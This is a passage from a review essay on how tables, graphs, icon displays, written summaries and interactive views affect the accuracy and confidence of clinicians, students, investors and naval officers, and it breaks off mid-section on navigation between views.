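### Response rates and failure rates

The largest difference in the experiment was between two versions of the table. Some doctors saw the percentage of patients who responded to each treatment, and others saw the percentage for whom it failed. Of those who saw failure rates, 93% decided to stop, against 47% of those who saw response rates. These percentages correspond to 14 of 15 doctors and 9 of 19. The two tables were informationally equivalent, because every patient counted as either a response or a failure:

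| | Better treatment | Other treatment | Larger figure divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded | 88% | 62% | 1.4 |
| Failed | 12% | 38% | 3.2 |

Researchers call this a framing effect. Positive framing presents the gains, and negative framing presents the losses. Elting and colleagues explain the effect by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. The last column suggests another explanation, that readers may compare the figures as ratios. The difference is 26 percentage points either way, but the failure rates are much further apart as a ratio than the success rates. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Framing also doesn't affect doctors this strongly in every setting, since their experience and existing views of a treatment can weaken the effect.

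Framing also complicates the comparison between displays, because the table's 68% is an average of two versions with very different results. Doctors who saw the failure-rate table stopped more often than doctors who saw icons (93% against 82%). So a hospital that wanted more doctors to stop in such cases might not need icons. It could keep the tables that most of its doctors prefer and show failure rates in them. But showing failures is not enough in every format, because the pie charts and bar graphs also showed them and only 56% of the doctors who saw those stopped.

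### Written summaries in neonatal intensive care

A neonatal intensive care unit looks after newborns who are premature or seriously ill. Monitors continuously record each baby's heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood gases, and staff usually see these as lines on a graph. Graphs seem to suit this data according to the theory of cognitive fit, because changes over time are a standard example of spatial information.

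van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, describe an experiment from 2005 in which Law and others tested this with 40 neonatal doctors and nurses. The staff saw recordings from real babies and chose what to do next from a list of 18 actions, including "no action". Half of the cases appeared as graphs and half as summaries that two experts had written. The experts described how the readings changed but left out any medical interpretation. The staff chose more of the appropriate actions with the text and took about as long with either format. Most of them nevertheless said they preferred the graphs.

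Some of these summaries took experts several hours to write, which is too long for a busy ward. Van der Meulen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment and added summaries written by a computer program called BT-45. Their 35 participants included every junior and senior doctor on the unit. Each participant saw eight cases as graphs, eight as expert text and eight as computer text, with up to three minutes per case. Each case covered about 45 minutes of readings.

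The score for a case was the share of the appropriate actions that a person chose minus the share of the inappropriate ones. For example, someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score:

1/2 − 2/13 = 0.35

| Format | Average score | Junior nurses' score | Time to first appropriate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert text | 0.39 | 0.43 | 77 seconds |
| Computer text | 0.34 | 0.28 | 79 seconds |
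| Graphs | 0.33 | 0.31 | 73 seconds |

Van der Meulen and colleagues found that clinicians did significantly better with the expert text than with the graphs when those two were compared directly, but the comparison of all three formats fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). They argue that the advantage is real because it also appeared in 2005 and because a separate analysis by case rather than by person gave a clear result. The gain of 0.06 is small. In cases with two appropriate actions, each worth half a point, it amounts to one more appropriate action in about every eight cases. Junior nurses seemed to gain the most, but the differences between staff groups were not reliable.

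The computer text did no better than the graphs, so the benefit seems more likely to have come from what the experts chose to write down than from prose being easier to use than a graph. Graphs from a ward contain many false readings. When a probe falls off, for example, its line drops to zero, and the reader has to recognise that the baby is fine. The experts had already removed such errors and picked out the sustained changes, so their text was not informationally equivalent to the graphs. In Larkin and Simon's terms, they had done much of the search and recognition before the reader started.

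The experiment may have exaggerated the benefit of the expert text, because the three clinicians who wrote the summaries also decided which actions counted as appropriate. A computer scientist checked the texts for medical interpretation, but the clinicians' opinions could still have influenced which changes they mentioned. If so, people who read the text would tend to agree with the experts, whether or not the experts were right. Other clinicians could have marked the answers to avoid this problem.

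### When a program selects the events

Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, looked for the causes of BT-45's lower scores. The program finds patterns in the readings, groups related events, decides which to mention and then writes the sentences. Reiter and colleagues sorted the cases by the main action that the baby needed:

| Main action needed | Score with expert text | Score with computer text |
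|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Extubate (remove the breathing tube) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Adjust air pressure for breathing support | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The experts' whole advantage came from the first three kinds of case. On the other five, the program's text did about as well or slightly better.

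BT-45 gave priority to medically important events and usually left out readings it classified as sensor errors. This is good practice when a baby needs treatment, but in the equipment cases, where the sensor was the problem, it removed the evidence. In one such case, the expert text mentioned several false oxygen-saturation readings and spikes in both blood-gas readings. The program's text mentioned only one blood-gas spike and didn't identify any reading as false.

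Leaving out information also made the remaining text confusing. BT-45 reported that a baby's blood oxygen "suddenly decreased" to 8.1 and, two sentences later, that it "suddenly decreased" to 9.3. In between, the reading had jumped to about 19. BT-45 had correctly classified the jump as a sensor error and omitted it, so the second decrease made no sense to readers.

The program could also mislead readers about when events happened. When staff tried three times to insert a line into a vein, the program treated the attempts as a single event and gave the time of the first, 13:53. If the last attempt had succeeded at 14:08, the program would have reported a successful insertion at 13:53, 15 minutes too early.

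In the temperature cases, BT-45 often reported the right facts but failed to connect them. A baby whose hands and feet are cooling while its body stays warm needs different care from one that is cooling all over. The expert wrote in one sentence that a baby was "warm centrally" and that its toe temperature was drifting down. BT-45 gave two starting temperatures and reported the fall in one of them in a separate paragraph. It was also poor at summarizing periods in which little happened, which may be why readers did worse when the right choice was to do nothing.

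Mentioning more of the events the experts chose might not be enough to fix this. BT-45 and the experts mentioned quite different events, with an average overlap of only 0.21 on a measure where 1 means identical lists, but BT-45's texts did not score closer to the experts' when the overlap was greater. Reiter and colleagues suggest that BT-45 could first diagnose whether staff should attend to the baby or to the sensors, and then choose events to match, though they are unsure whether this is feasible or desirable. If the diagnosis were wrong, BT-45 might leave out the readings that would let a nurse notice the mistake, whereas the graph, though harder to read, still contains them. Summaries written by AI agents carry the same risk.

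### Text in two experiments outside medicine

Prose may still have some advantage of its own. Sanfey and Hastie tested this in *Does Evidence Presentation Format Affect Judgment?* (1998) by asking people to predict runners' marathon finishing times. They presented each runner's age, past performance, training and motivation in one of eight formats: a table, a short text, a longer life story or one of five kinds of bar graph. They then used regression to estimate how much weight people gave each fact.

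People who read the short text or the story made the most accurate predictions, and they relied more than others on motivation and past performance. Sanfey and Hastie's explanation is that people judge evidence by building an account of why things happened. A sentence about a determined runner with fast earlier races fits easily into such an account, while the same facts shown as bars of different heights may look like unrelated measurements. If this explanation is right, prose helps by changing which facts people take seriously, and it should make predictions less accurate when the facts that make the best story predict the outcome poorly.

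In *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016) tested computer-written text with an online game. The 442 players saw uncertain forecasts of rain and temperature as graphs, text or both, and decided where to send an ice-cream seller. They also rated their confidence, and the more confident they were, the more game money they won or lost. The graphs were the ones people had understood best in earlier research.

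| Format | Average winnings | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 81 | 78.5% |
| Text only | 101 | 66% |
| Graphs and text | 118 | 83.7% |

Players who saw both text and graphs won significantly more than players who saw only graphs. Players who saw only text also won more than those who saw only graphs, even though they were the least confident. Confidence was thus a poor guide to how much a format helped. But confidence also determined how much players bet, so cautious players lost less when they were wrong. Some of the gain from text may have come from smaller bets rather than better choices of where to send the seller.

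The effect of format also differed between women and men. Women won 114 with text alone and 61 with graphs alone, while men won similar amounts with every format. Gkatzia and colleagues conclude that the overall benefit came largely from the women's results, and that systems should adapt their displays to the user.

Their two styles of text also contained different amounts of information. For a 30% chance of rain, one style described rain as "possible - less likely than not", while the other imitated television forecasters and gave only "Mainly dry with sunny spells". Players won similar amounts with both styles, so they apparently lost little when the text left out the probability. Knowing that rain was unlikely may have been enough for this game, but someone deciding whether to salt a car park needs to know more than that frost is unlikely, because even a 10% chance justifies salting.

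*Effect of different visual presentations on the public's comprehension of prognostic information* reports two online trials with members of the public. People who saw an icon display, a bar graph or a line graph understood the likely course of an illness no better than people who saw only text.

### Why doctors may prefer the wrong display

None of the cancer doctors in Elting and colleagues' study preferred the icons, and eight expressed open contempt for the display. In earlier studies, nurses and students had often liked icons, but physicians had generally preferred tables. Members of the public were more receptive to icons than the cancer doctors were. In *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, 34% of 407 people preferred icons for comparing treatment risks and 66% preferred bars. Many who chose the bars liked the number printed above each one, so the numbers may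 partly explain their preference.

Familiarity could explain much of this, because medical data usually come in tables. It could also explain the results of a recent experiment, although the clinicians there preferred a different format. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung diseases with help from a conversational AI, which explained each diagnosis as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, or text with the key evidence highlighted.

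| Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time | Trust, out of 5 | Doctors who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 | 8 |
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 | 5 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 | 2 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 | 3 |

Four doctors had no preference. Doctors trusted highlighted text the most, although Chu and colleagues had expected them to trust it the least. Those who chose it said it was the format they knew best from other AI systems and that it kept the whole case in view. Doctors trusted the table the least, although they were fastest with it and about as accurate as with any other format.

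These results can't establish which explanation leads to the best diagnoses. The doctors chose from three possible answers and were nearly always right, so no format could help much. Each doctor diagnosed ten cases per format, for a total of 220 diagnoses per format, and the best and worst formats differed by only four correct diagnoses. But trust varied widely between formats that were almost equally accurate, so a hospital could learn little from doctors' trust about which format helped them most. Elting and colleagues feared that clinicians who choose their own displays may similarly pick the one they know best instead of the one that leads to the best decisions.

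## People choosing their own display: drug facts and weather maps

Despite Elting and colleagues' worry, letting people choose their own display could help. People differ in how well they read graphs, so no format suits everyone, and a person may know their own strengths better than a designer does. The experiments described so far can't show whether choosing helps, because researchers nearly always assigned the displays and asked about preferences separately.

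### Numbers or graphs for drug facts

Psychologists distinguish graph literacy, the ability to read graphs, from numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities. One test of graph literacy has 13 questions. Four ask for a value shown on the graph, four ask how several values are related, and five ask for a prediction or conclusion that goes beyond the data.

Earlier research found that graphs particularly help people with high graph literacy, while people with low graph literacy may do better with plain numbers. Doctors would ideally give each patient the format that suits them, but they can hardly test graph literacy at the start of a consultation. In *The Lure of Beauty*, Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) tried the easier method of letting people choose a format.

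In one study, 160 students at the University of Granada received a printed sheet about aspirin, ibuprofen and paracetamol. It showed how many patients benefited from each drug and how many had side effects, compared with a placebo. Half of the students saw brief samples of the information as numbers and as graphs, then chose a format. The other half were randomly assigned one.

All the students then answered eight questions about exact figures, such as how many patients benefited from ibuprofen who would not have benefited from a placebo, and five about the gist, such as which drug caused side effects least often. They first answered with the sheet in front of them, then again from memory two hours later, after a lecture on an unrelated subject.

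Of the 80 students who could choose a format, 50 chose graphs and 30 chose numbers. The two groups scored almost the same on graph literacy (82% and 83%) and similarly on numeracy (81% and 83%). If students had chosen the format that suited them, the graph group should have had higher graph literacy.

| Correct answers | With a choice | Without a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures, sheet in view | 84% | 76% |
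| Exact figures, from memory | 50% | 48% |
| Gist, sheet in view | 83% | 86% |
| Gist, from memory | 70% | 74% |
| Overall | 71.7% | 70.8% |

Having a choice made almost no difference overall. Students with a choice scored about five points higher on average on the exact figures, a statistically significant difference. But most of this gain came from the first round, when they could read the answers off the sheet, and two hours later the gain was only two points. The average gain also largely disappeared when Gaissmaier and colleagues changed how their statistical model took numeracy into account. Students with a choice did no better on the gist questions, which may matter more when people decide about a treatment.

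Some students may have answered the gist questions by comparing the drugs directly and ignoring the placebo. When Gaissmaier and colleagues marked the answers on that basis, students who could choose their display knew significantly more overall than those who could not (77.0% against 73.9%). The gain again came from knowing the exact figures.

As in earlier research, the better format depended on graph literacy:

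| | Correct with numbers | Correct with graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Low graph literacy | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| High graph literacy | 70.3% | 77.4% |

Only the difference for students with low graph literacy was statistically reliable, but the table still allows a rough estimate of what good choices could have achieved. If every student with low graph literacy had chosen numbers and every student with high graph literacy had chosen graphs, the average score would have been about 76% or 77%, roughly six points higher than when formats were assigned at random.

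The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.9 points, so it would probably have shown a benefit if the students had chosen almost perfectly. It could easily have missed a benefit if they had chosen only somewhat better than chance. The two groups had nearly identical graph literacy, which is stronger evidence that the students did not match the format to their ability.

Looking only at students who had a choice could have exaggerated the advantage of numbers. Those who chose numbers scored 76.5%, almost eight points higher than the 68.9% scored by those who chose graphs. Among students without a choice, the difference was only about two points, though chance could explain the gap between the eight-point and two-point differences.

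### Why the students took the graphs

The students rated the graphs as more attractive than the numbers (3.77 against 3.20 on a five-point scale). They also found a format more attractive when they had chosen it than when they had been randomly assigned it. Gaissmaier and colleagues conclude that people choose a format largely by its attractiveness.

However, the students rated the formats after choosing, and people tend to like things more once they have chosen them, so the choice itself may have caused some of the attraction. Gaissmaier and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains everything. If choosing a format made it look better in every way, students who chose numbers should also have rated them as more accessible, and they did not.

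Students who chose graphs rated them as more accessible than did students who were given graphs at random (3.57 against 3.13), on a scale that included how comprehensible and useful the information was. But they knew no more about the drugs, and across all the students, accessibility ratings were almost unrelated to knowledge.

So people may well be trying to choose the format they understand, but have a poor sense of which one that is. *Tailoring the visual communication of climate projections for local adaptation practitioners* reports a similar result among people in Britain and Germany who work on preparing their areas for climate change. They preferred the graphs they felt they understood, but their preferences did not match how well they actually understood them. These professionals were judging graphs of the kind they might use at work, so the problem is not limited to students with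 nothing at stake.

Other research on this point is mixed. Gaissmaier and colleagues cite four studies in which preference was unrelated to understanding and two in which people did better with the formats they preferred. In most of these studies, people stated their preferences after working with several formats, whereas the students in Granada had seen only a brief sample. The students also had higher graph literacy (81%) than national samples from Germany and the United States (about 72%). Poor choices might matter more in a group with more people who struggle with graphs.

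### Weather maps with unnecessary detail

Reading a display well and knowing which display suits a task are separate skills. Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012), in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, call the second metarepresentational competence. They tested it by having undergraduates answer questions from weather maps and judge which maps would work best. Some of the maps showed information the task did not require.

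The extra information slowed the students down and led to more errors. In a second experiment, which tracked their eyes, students looked more often at the irrelevant parts of complex, realistic-looking maps, and even at the relevant parts. This suggests that the clutter made the useful information harder to take in.

Students nevertheless favoured the complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time, so their judgment was imperfect but far from useless.

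In a third experiment, experienced meteorologists were no better than students at judging the maps. They were as likely as students to prefer geographically realistic maps and more likely to want extra weather variables, but they too were slower and less accurate with complex maps than with simple ones.

The meteorologists may have known which map suited their usual work but not adjusted their choice to the task they were given. Hegarty suggests, in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users, Less May Be More*, that the extra information could be useful in some situations. A forecaster predicting tomorrow's weather may need variables that get in the way of a narrower judgment.

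These results show which maps people favour and how well they read each one, but not how much people lose by choosing for themselves.

A designer who knows the task can remove much of the problem. Hegarty (2011), in a review of research on visual displays, describes a task that involved inferring wind direction from a weather map. Wind direction depends on air pressure, so the temperatures on the map were irrelevant. When Fabrikant and colleagues muted the temperature colours and made the pressure systems stand out, people read the map faster and more accurately.

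Designers' instincts can be wrong too. For much of the 20th century, statisticians preferred bars to pie charts for showing proportions. Researchers who later ran careful experiments found that pie charts were just as good for some tasks and better for comparing combinations of parts. Letting designers choose the display instead of users may therefore achieve little if the designers' choice is also untested.

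### Naive realism

In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) trace people's preference for realistic displays to a mistaken belief about vision. Seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, so people assume a display that looks like the real scene will be just as easy to understand. But the brain takes in only a small part of a scene at a time and fills in the rest with assumptions, some of them wrong. Smallman and St. John call this misplaced faith in realistic displays naive realism.

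In their studies for the US Navy, users preferred small, realistic three-dimensional pictures of ships and aircraft to abstract military symbols and expected to do better with them, but they consistently identified the symbols better. Many real aircraft look alike, and so do realistic pictures of them, whereas the symbols are designed to be easy to tell apart. Perspective can also make two pictured aircraft seem to point the same way when one is flying level to the southeast and the other is descending to the east.

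People made a similar mistake about aids for noticing changes over time. People who monitor a busy screen often miss changes, especially after an interruption. Smallman and St. John tested two aids. An instant replay showed recent events again at high speed, while a tool called CHEX automatically detected important changes and listed them in a table. Many participants and other specialists in display design expected the replay to help. But people did worse with the replay than with no aid at all, because they missed new changes while using it. With CHEX, they responded up to 80% faster and missed no changes.

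The comparison tested more than format, because users had to find the changes themselves in the replay, while CHEX had already identified them. Experts had done much the same for the neonatal staff who read written summaries. Smallman and St. John also designed CHEX. Even so, their participants overestimated the replay and underestimated the table in their predictions.

Smallman and St. John also explain why experience doesn't correct such beliefs. In a realistic three-dimensional scene, people increasingly underestimate distances towards the back. They make the same mistake in the real world, but within arm's reach the error is too small to notice, and they learn from their own movements when they have misjudged. The error grows with distance, but they get no such correction further away. A person can therefore rely on realistic displays for years without discovering how often the displays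 mislead them.

Naive realism fits the preference for realistic-looking maps, but it can't explain every poor choice of display. Extra weather variables don't make a map look more like the landscape, and a graph of side effects isn't a realistic picture of anything. Physicians who dislike icon displays usually want a table instead, which is more abstract. People in all these cases may be choosing the display that feels easiest or most complete, and realism, beauty and familiarity can all produce that feeling.

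### When realistic detail helps

Realistic detail can help people use a map. Stevens and Carlson (2019), in *Is simpler always better?*, had 60 people memorise a map of an unfamiliar place and then judge directions within it. For example, they might have to judge where the school would be if they stood on the bridge facing the church. Those who had studied a detailed satellite map were more accurate and more confident than those who had studied a simple schematic one.

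The results probably differ from those for the weather maps because the tasks differ. Someone reading air pressure off a map doesn't need the terrain, but roofs and trees may be useful landmarks for someone who has to imagine standing in a place and turning to face another way. Stevens and Carlson had expected details to help people form a mental picture that they could view from new angles. A person who always picks the realistic map will therefore choose well for some tasks and badly for others.

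Experts' preferences might also be a useful guide for other people, even if experts sometimes choose badly for themselves. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, tested this with submarine officers. A submarine that only listens can tell the direction of a sound, but not the distance, speed or heading of its source. Computer programs estimate these, often with conflicting results, and an officer has to decide when the estimates are good enough to fire a torpedo. Waiting usually improves the estimates, but it also gives the target time to detect the submarine or move out of range.

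Kirschenbaum and colleagues inferred what experts prefer from where they looked. In a pilot study, five very experienced officers spent 66% of the time looking at maps and other spatial displays and 27% looking at tables and text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Looking at a display for longer doesn't necessarily mean preferring it, since people can also look longer at a display that confuses them.

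In the main experiment, 15 instructors at the US Navy's submarine school each handled two simulated targets. They saw the uncertainty about one target's position as a table of possible solutions, and the uncertainty about the other's on maps and plots. Seven instructors taught tactics and counted as experts, and eight taught other subjects, such as navigation.

The officers hit the target 80% of the time with the spatial display and 62% with the table. Only the non-experts did better with the spatial display, and their 75% hit rate with it was close to the experts' average of 84%. The officers talked aloud while they worked, and with the table more of their remarks were conclusions or projections that they could not have read directly from the screen. This suggests that they had to work out more in their heads with the table, as the theory of cognitive fit predicts for a spatial task.

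These figures are questionable. Fifteen officers with two targets each should produce 30 results, but the paper reports 37 (27 hits and 10 misses). In a simple comparison with a sample of about this size, a difference at least as large as the one between 80% and 62% would occur by chance about one time in four, although Kirschenbaum and colleagues report it as significant. The spatial display also contained slightly more information, because its plots covered every possible solution while the table listed only the most likely ones.

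None of these officers chose a display, so even if the result is right, it supports a different policy, which is to find out what experienced people rely on, test it and then give it to beginners. The weather maps show why the test is necessary, since a designer who copied the meteorologists' favourites would have given students maps that slowed them down.

### What would make choice work

The students in Granada chose a format before they could see how well they did with each one. The obvious remedy is to let people try every format and see their results before they choose. Some indirect evidence suggests that this would help. In DeSanctis and Jarvenpaa's forecasting experiment, feedback after each company seems to have removed the unjustified extra confidence of students who used tables. The meteorologists, by contrast, would rarely have learned from experience that a simpler map would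 have been quicker.

The trial would have to be long, though. Suppose a person's true scores are 76% with numbers and 67% with graphs, about the averages for students with low graph literacy. If they answered 13 questions in each format, the results would favor the better format only about 70% of the time, counting a tie as a coin flip. With 50 questions in each, this would rise to about 84%. A patient with one decision to make will never get that much practice, but someone who uses the same kind of display every day could work through past cases with known answers in each format before settling on one.

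It might be better for clinics to ask patients how well they read graphs, rather than which format they would like, and pick the format from the answer. People's ratings of their own graph literacy agree moderately well with their test results, as Gaissmaier and colleagues note, but the students did not seem to use this knowledge when they chose a format. Researchers would still have to check that picking formats this way leads to better understanding than giving everyone numbers, which worked better on average in Granada.

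Training is another possibility. In *Cognition, Metacognition, and the Design of Maps*, Hegarty argues for broader education in visual literacy, including the principles of graphic design. Many people lack the basic skills to compare displays. Hegarty's 2011 review describes an experiment by Shah and Carpenter in which people could not tell that two line graphs showed the same data with the variables in different positions. The cancer doctors made the same mistake with their four displays. People who think two displays contain different information can hardly judge which display presents the information better.

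Better design can also make the choice less important. Smallman and St. John report that people performed well with simplified icons, which combined features of the realistic pictures and the military symbols, and also liked them. Gaissmaier and colleagues recommend adding numbers and a short written description to graphs of medical risks. Earlier studies had found that these additions help people with low graph literacy.

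Choosing also takes time and attention. In an experiment Hegarty describes, Yeh and Wickens let people remove irrelevant variables from a display. Deciding to remove them hindered people more than the clutter did, so people may do better if they choose a display before they start.

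## Investors and managers who can switch or manipulate their views

Someone who picks a display before starting has to use it for every part of the task, even if another format would suit some parts better. Saket and Endert (2017) tested tables and four kinds of chart on ten tasks and found that the best display often changed with the task. Pie charts, for example, were among the best for finding the largest or smallest value but less useful for seeing whether two attributes were correlated. Unlike the students in Granada, participants also tended to prefer the displays they were most accurate with, so some users might switch to the right view without help.

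In *The Data Says Otherwise* (2024), people checked claims about data under time pressure and were correct about 90% of the time with tables and 91% with charts. But those with charts did much better on claims that two things were associated (88% against 68%) and worse on claims about outliers. A person who could switch between tables and charts might get the better result on both kinds of claim.

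Users can also check one view against another, as when someone reviewing an AI agent's work compares a summary with the full log. But switching takes time, and users have to remember what the last view showed. They may stop at whichever view agrees with their first guess. Controlling a display may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Researchers have measured the effect on confidence most directly. There is a little evidence on time and on cross-checking, but apparently none on memory or on whether people stop switching too soon.

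### Confidence and accuracy in an investment task

Tang, Hess and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Visualization and Interactivity on Calibration in Financial Decision-Making*, separated the effect of seeing graphs from the effect of being able to manipulate a display. They asked 157 business students to imagine investing in one of three insurance companies, and gave them the companies' income statements for 2003 to 2006. The students answered eight questions without a calculator and rated their confidence in each answer. The easiest question was to find a single figure, company B's "other income" in 2005. A harder one was to identify the company with the largest gap between its best and worst yearly growth in pre-tax income. The last was to forecast how the companies would rank on growth the following year.

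Each student used one of four versions of a website. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | Correct | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tables | 64.5% | 75.8% | 11.3 points |
| Tables with filters | 65.3% | 84.1% | 18.7 points |
| Fixed tables and a line graph | 70.9% | 85.3% | 14.4 points |
| Tables and graphs with filters and a choice of chart type | 80.2% | 86.0% | 5.8 points |

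Either feature alone raised confidence by eight to ten points, but only the students with both were significantly more accurate than those with fixed tables. They scored almost 16 points higher, or about one and a quarter more correct answers out of eight, which is a large effect, close to one standard deviation. In this experiment, a graph raised confidence but not accuracy only when it was largely fixed, though Eberhard's review counts Tang and colleagues' work among the studies in which graphs had that effect.

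Tang and colleagues conclude that designers should offer graphs and interactivity together, because either one alone makes people overconfident. Students with both features were significantly less overconfident than students with only one, but the evidence that one feature is worse than none is weaker. Judging by the reported averages, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between filtered and fixed tables about one time in 14, and one as large as that between the line graph and fixed tables almost half the time. Students with both features were not significantly less overconfident than students with neither.

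It is also uncertain whether the two features strengthen each other. Students with both averaged 80% accuracy, compared with about 72% if the two effects had just added up, but chance would produce an extra gain of that size about one time in seven.

The filters made people more confident without improving their answers. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because control over a display makes people feel more involved and more in charge of the result. They cite a 1994 experiment by Kottemann, Davis and Remus in which people who made decisions with a computer's help became more confident but no more accurate. The filters may also have made each figure quicker to find, and people can feel more confident in answers that come easily.

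The experiment did not test switching on its own. Students with the fullest version could remove items, plot any combination of the rest, and change between bar, column and line charts, while students with filtered tables could only remove items. The gain in accuracy could have come from any of the extra controls. For instance, a student asked about pre-tax income could have plotted that one item for all three companies and never changed the chart type. Because seven of the eight questions had answers in the statements, the experiment mostly measured how well students read financial data rather than how well they would invest.

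Research on real investors' tools has a similar limitation. Perdana, in *Does Visualization Matter?*, found that non-professional investors were more adept at using mental shortcuts with interactive visualization than without it. Perdana and Robb acknowledge that another experiment, with 404 participants, in *Interactive data visualisation for accounting information* (Perdana, Robb and Rohde, 2018) assessed interactive visualization as a whole, so it can't show how much the interactivity contributed.

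### What investors can miss

Many companies now publish their accounts in a format called XBRL, which labels each figure so that software can extract it and build tables or charts on request. *Interactive data and retail investor decision making* describes an experiment comparing this interactive data with ordinary PDF reports. To compare companies fairly, participants had to find information in the footnotes and use it to adjust financial ratios. They did this no better with the interactive data, although they considered that format quick and "accurate". Software that calculates a ratio automatically can give an investor less reason to ask whether the ratio needs adjusting.

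Investors who build their own displays can also remove a safeguard without noticing. Some companies publish "pro forma" profits, which depart from standard accounting rules, and US regulators require them to show how these relate to the official figures. IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011) notes that an investor can use an interactive tool to display the pro forma figures without this reconciliation. Regulators who check what a company publishes cannot also check what each investor chooses to view.

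### Controls that add no information

In the financial experiments, the people with more controls could often see information that the others could not. Mosca, Ottley and Chang (2021) removed this difference in *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* They gave 472 people a problem about a disease test. In a group of 100 people, 6 have the disease and 94 do not. The test is positive for 4 of the 6 people with the disease and 16 of the 94 without it. Participants had to work out how many people test positive (20) and how many of those have the disease (4).

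All participants read the problem as text next to an icon display of the 100 people. About half also had checkboxes that could hide any group in the display, such as the people who tested negative. Participants who used the checkboxes well would see only the icons needed for the answer.

The checkboxes didn't help. With them, 53% of participants answered both questions correctly, compared with 57% of those with a fixed display, and chance could easily explain the difference. Most people with checkboxes (57%) never used them. Those who did were right far more often than those who didn't (70% against 40%), probably because the people who took the problem seriously were also the ones who tried the checkboxes. If the checkboxes had improved people's reasoning, the group that had them should have done better overall than the group that didn't.

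Mosca and colleagues then tried five kinds of control on another 1,980 people, and none improved accuracy. One control highlighted the matching icons when a person moved the mouse over part of the text. Among people good at spatial reasoning, those with this control did worse than those with the fixed display, by somewhere between 9 and 30 percentage points. However, Mosca and colleagues reused the fixed-display group from the first experiment, whose members had been paid $1.80 instead of $0.80. Some of the difference could come from better-paid people trying harder.

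No experiment since 2020 seems to have randomly given some people a fixed format and let others switch between formats, such as a table and a graph of the same data. The checkbox experiment is the nearest, but it tested filtering. An older trial, described in *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics*, came closer in one respect because it let some people switch views, though only between two versions of one format. Ancker and others showed people health risks in one of four icon displays. Two were fixed, one with the affected people grouped together and the other with them scattered at random. The third let people switch between these two arrangements, and the fourth made them click to uncover the icons. The grouped arrangement makes the number of affected people easier to see, while the scattered one conveys that nobody can predict who they will be.

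Research on health risks gives little reason to expect such controls to help much. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, reviewed 24 studies of animated or interactive displays, including some that let people switch between grouped and scattered icons. They found no strong evidence that these displays improved understanding, perceptions of risk or health behaviour compared with static ones, and some displays had worse results. Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman (2011), in *Cool but Counterproductive*, had some of their 3,371 participants draw graphs of the side effects of two treatments, on the theory that doing so would help them remember the numbers. These participants were worse than the others at picking the better treatment.

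Most of these problems involved only a few numbers, which fit on one screen. It is therefore unclear whether switching helps with larger data sets, where no single view can show everything and people may have to move between views to make a decision.

### Showing both formats at once

A designer could avoid the need to switch by putting a table and a graph side by side. In Gkatzia and colleagues' weather game, players with both text and graphs won more than players with only one of them, but other results are less encouraging. *Analysing the use of graphs to represent the results of Systematic Reviews* (2021) reports a test of tables, graphs and a mixture of the two for summarizing software engineering research. Readers' scores did not differ significantly between the three formats. The format did affect how long readers took, but adding tables to the graphs did not significantly change their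 time. Mosca and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people seemed to reason worse about probabilities when a picture accompanied the text.

One possible reason is that readers have to connect the two displays themselves. In *Visualization enhances Problem Solving in multi-Qubit Systems* (2025), 30 people solved quantum computing problems in mathematical notation, with and without a diagram. The diagram improved accuracy more for people who switched between it and the notation less often. This result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, and the cause could run the other way, since struggling participants probably look back and forth more. The diagrams also made people more confident in their answers.

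Some people use a second view to check their work. *Nonvisual Support for Understanding and Reasoning about Data Structures* (2026) describes eight people exploring data structures through three nonvisual displays, including a tactile graphic. Seven used the tactile graphic over 89% of the time, so they rarely switched. When they did, it was often to confirm an answer, and one described wanting to "do a double check with the tactile graphic". The participants also said having the same structure in several forms helped them learn to read each one. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the checks caught mistakes or only made people surer of answers they already had.

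*The influence of presentation formats on information processing* studied managers' decisions under conditions closer to real work. In the study, 42 MBA students ran a simulated summer restaurant for 17 weeks and tried to maximize profit. They started with graphs, tables or both, and could use spreadsheets, calculators and paper. They thought aloud so the researchers could follow their reasoning.

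The effect was clearest in the harder of two versions of the task. Students who started with graphs mostly reasoned by eye, while those who started with tables mostly calculated. Students who calculated made significantly higher profits. This does not prove that tables caused the higher profits, because the comparison was between ways of reasoning and the better students may have been more inclined to calculate. Each combination of format and task also had only a few students.

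Still, the students' behaviour suggests that tables should come first. Those who could use a spreadsheet made graphs from the tables when they needed them. Someone given only a graph can't recover the exact figures from it. The best performers needed those figures for their calculations, so the researchers recommend that systems that show graphs also give easy access to the underlying data.

### Moving between views

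When a system offers several views, how people move between them matters. González and Kasper (1997), in *Animation in User Interfaces Designed for Decision Support Systems*, tested two kinds of navigation on 89 business students. Some students could jump to any image, while others had to step forwards or backwards through a fixed sequence.

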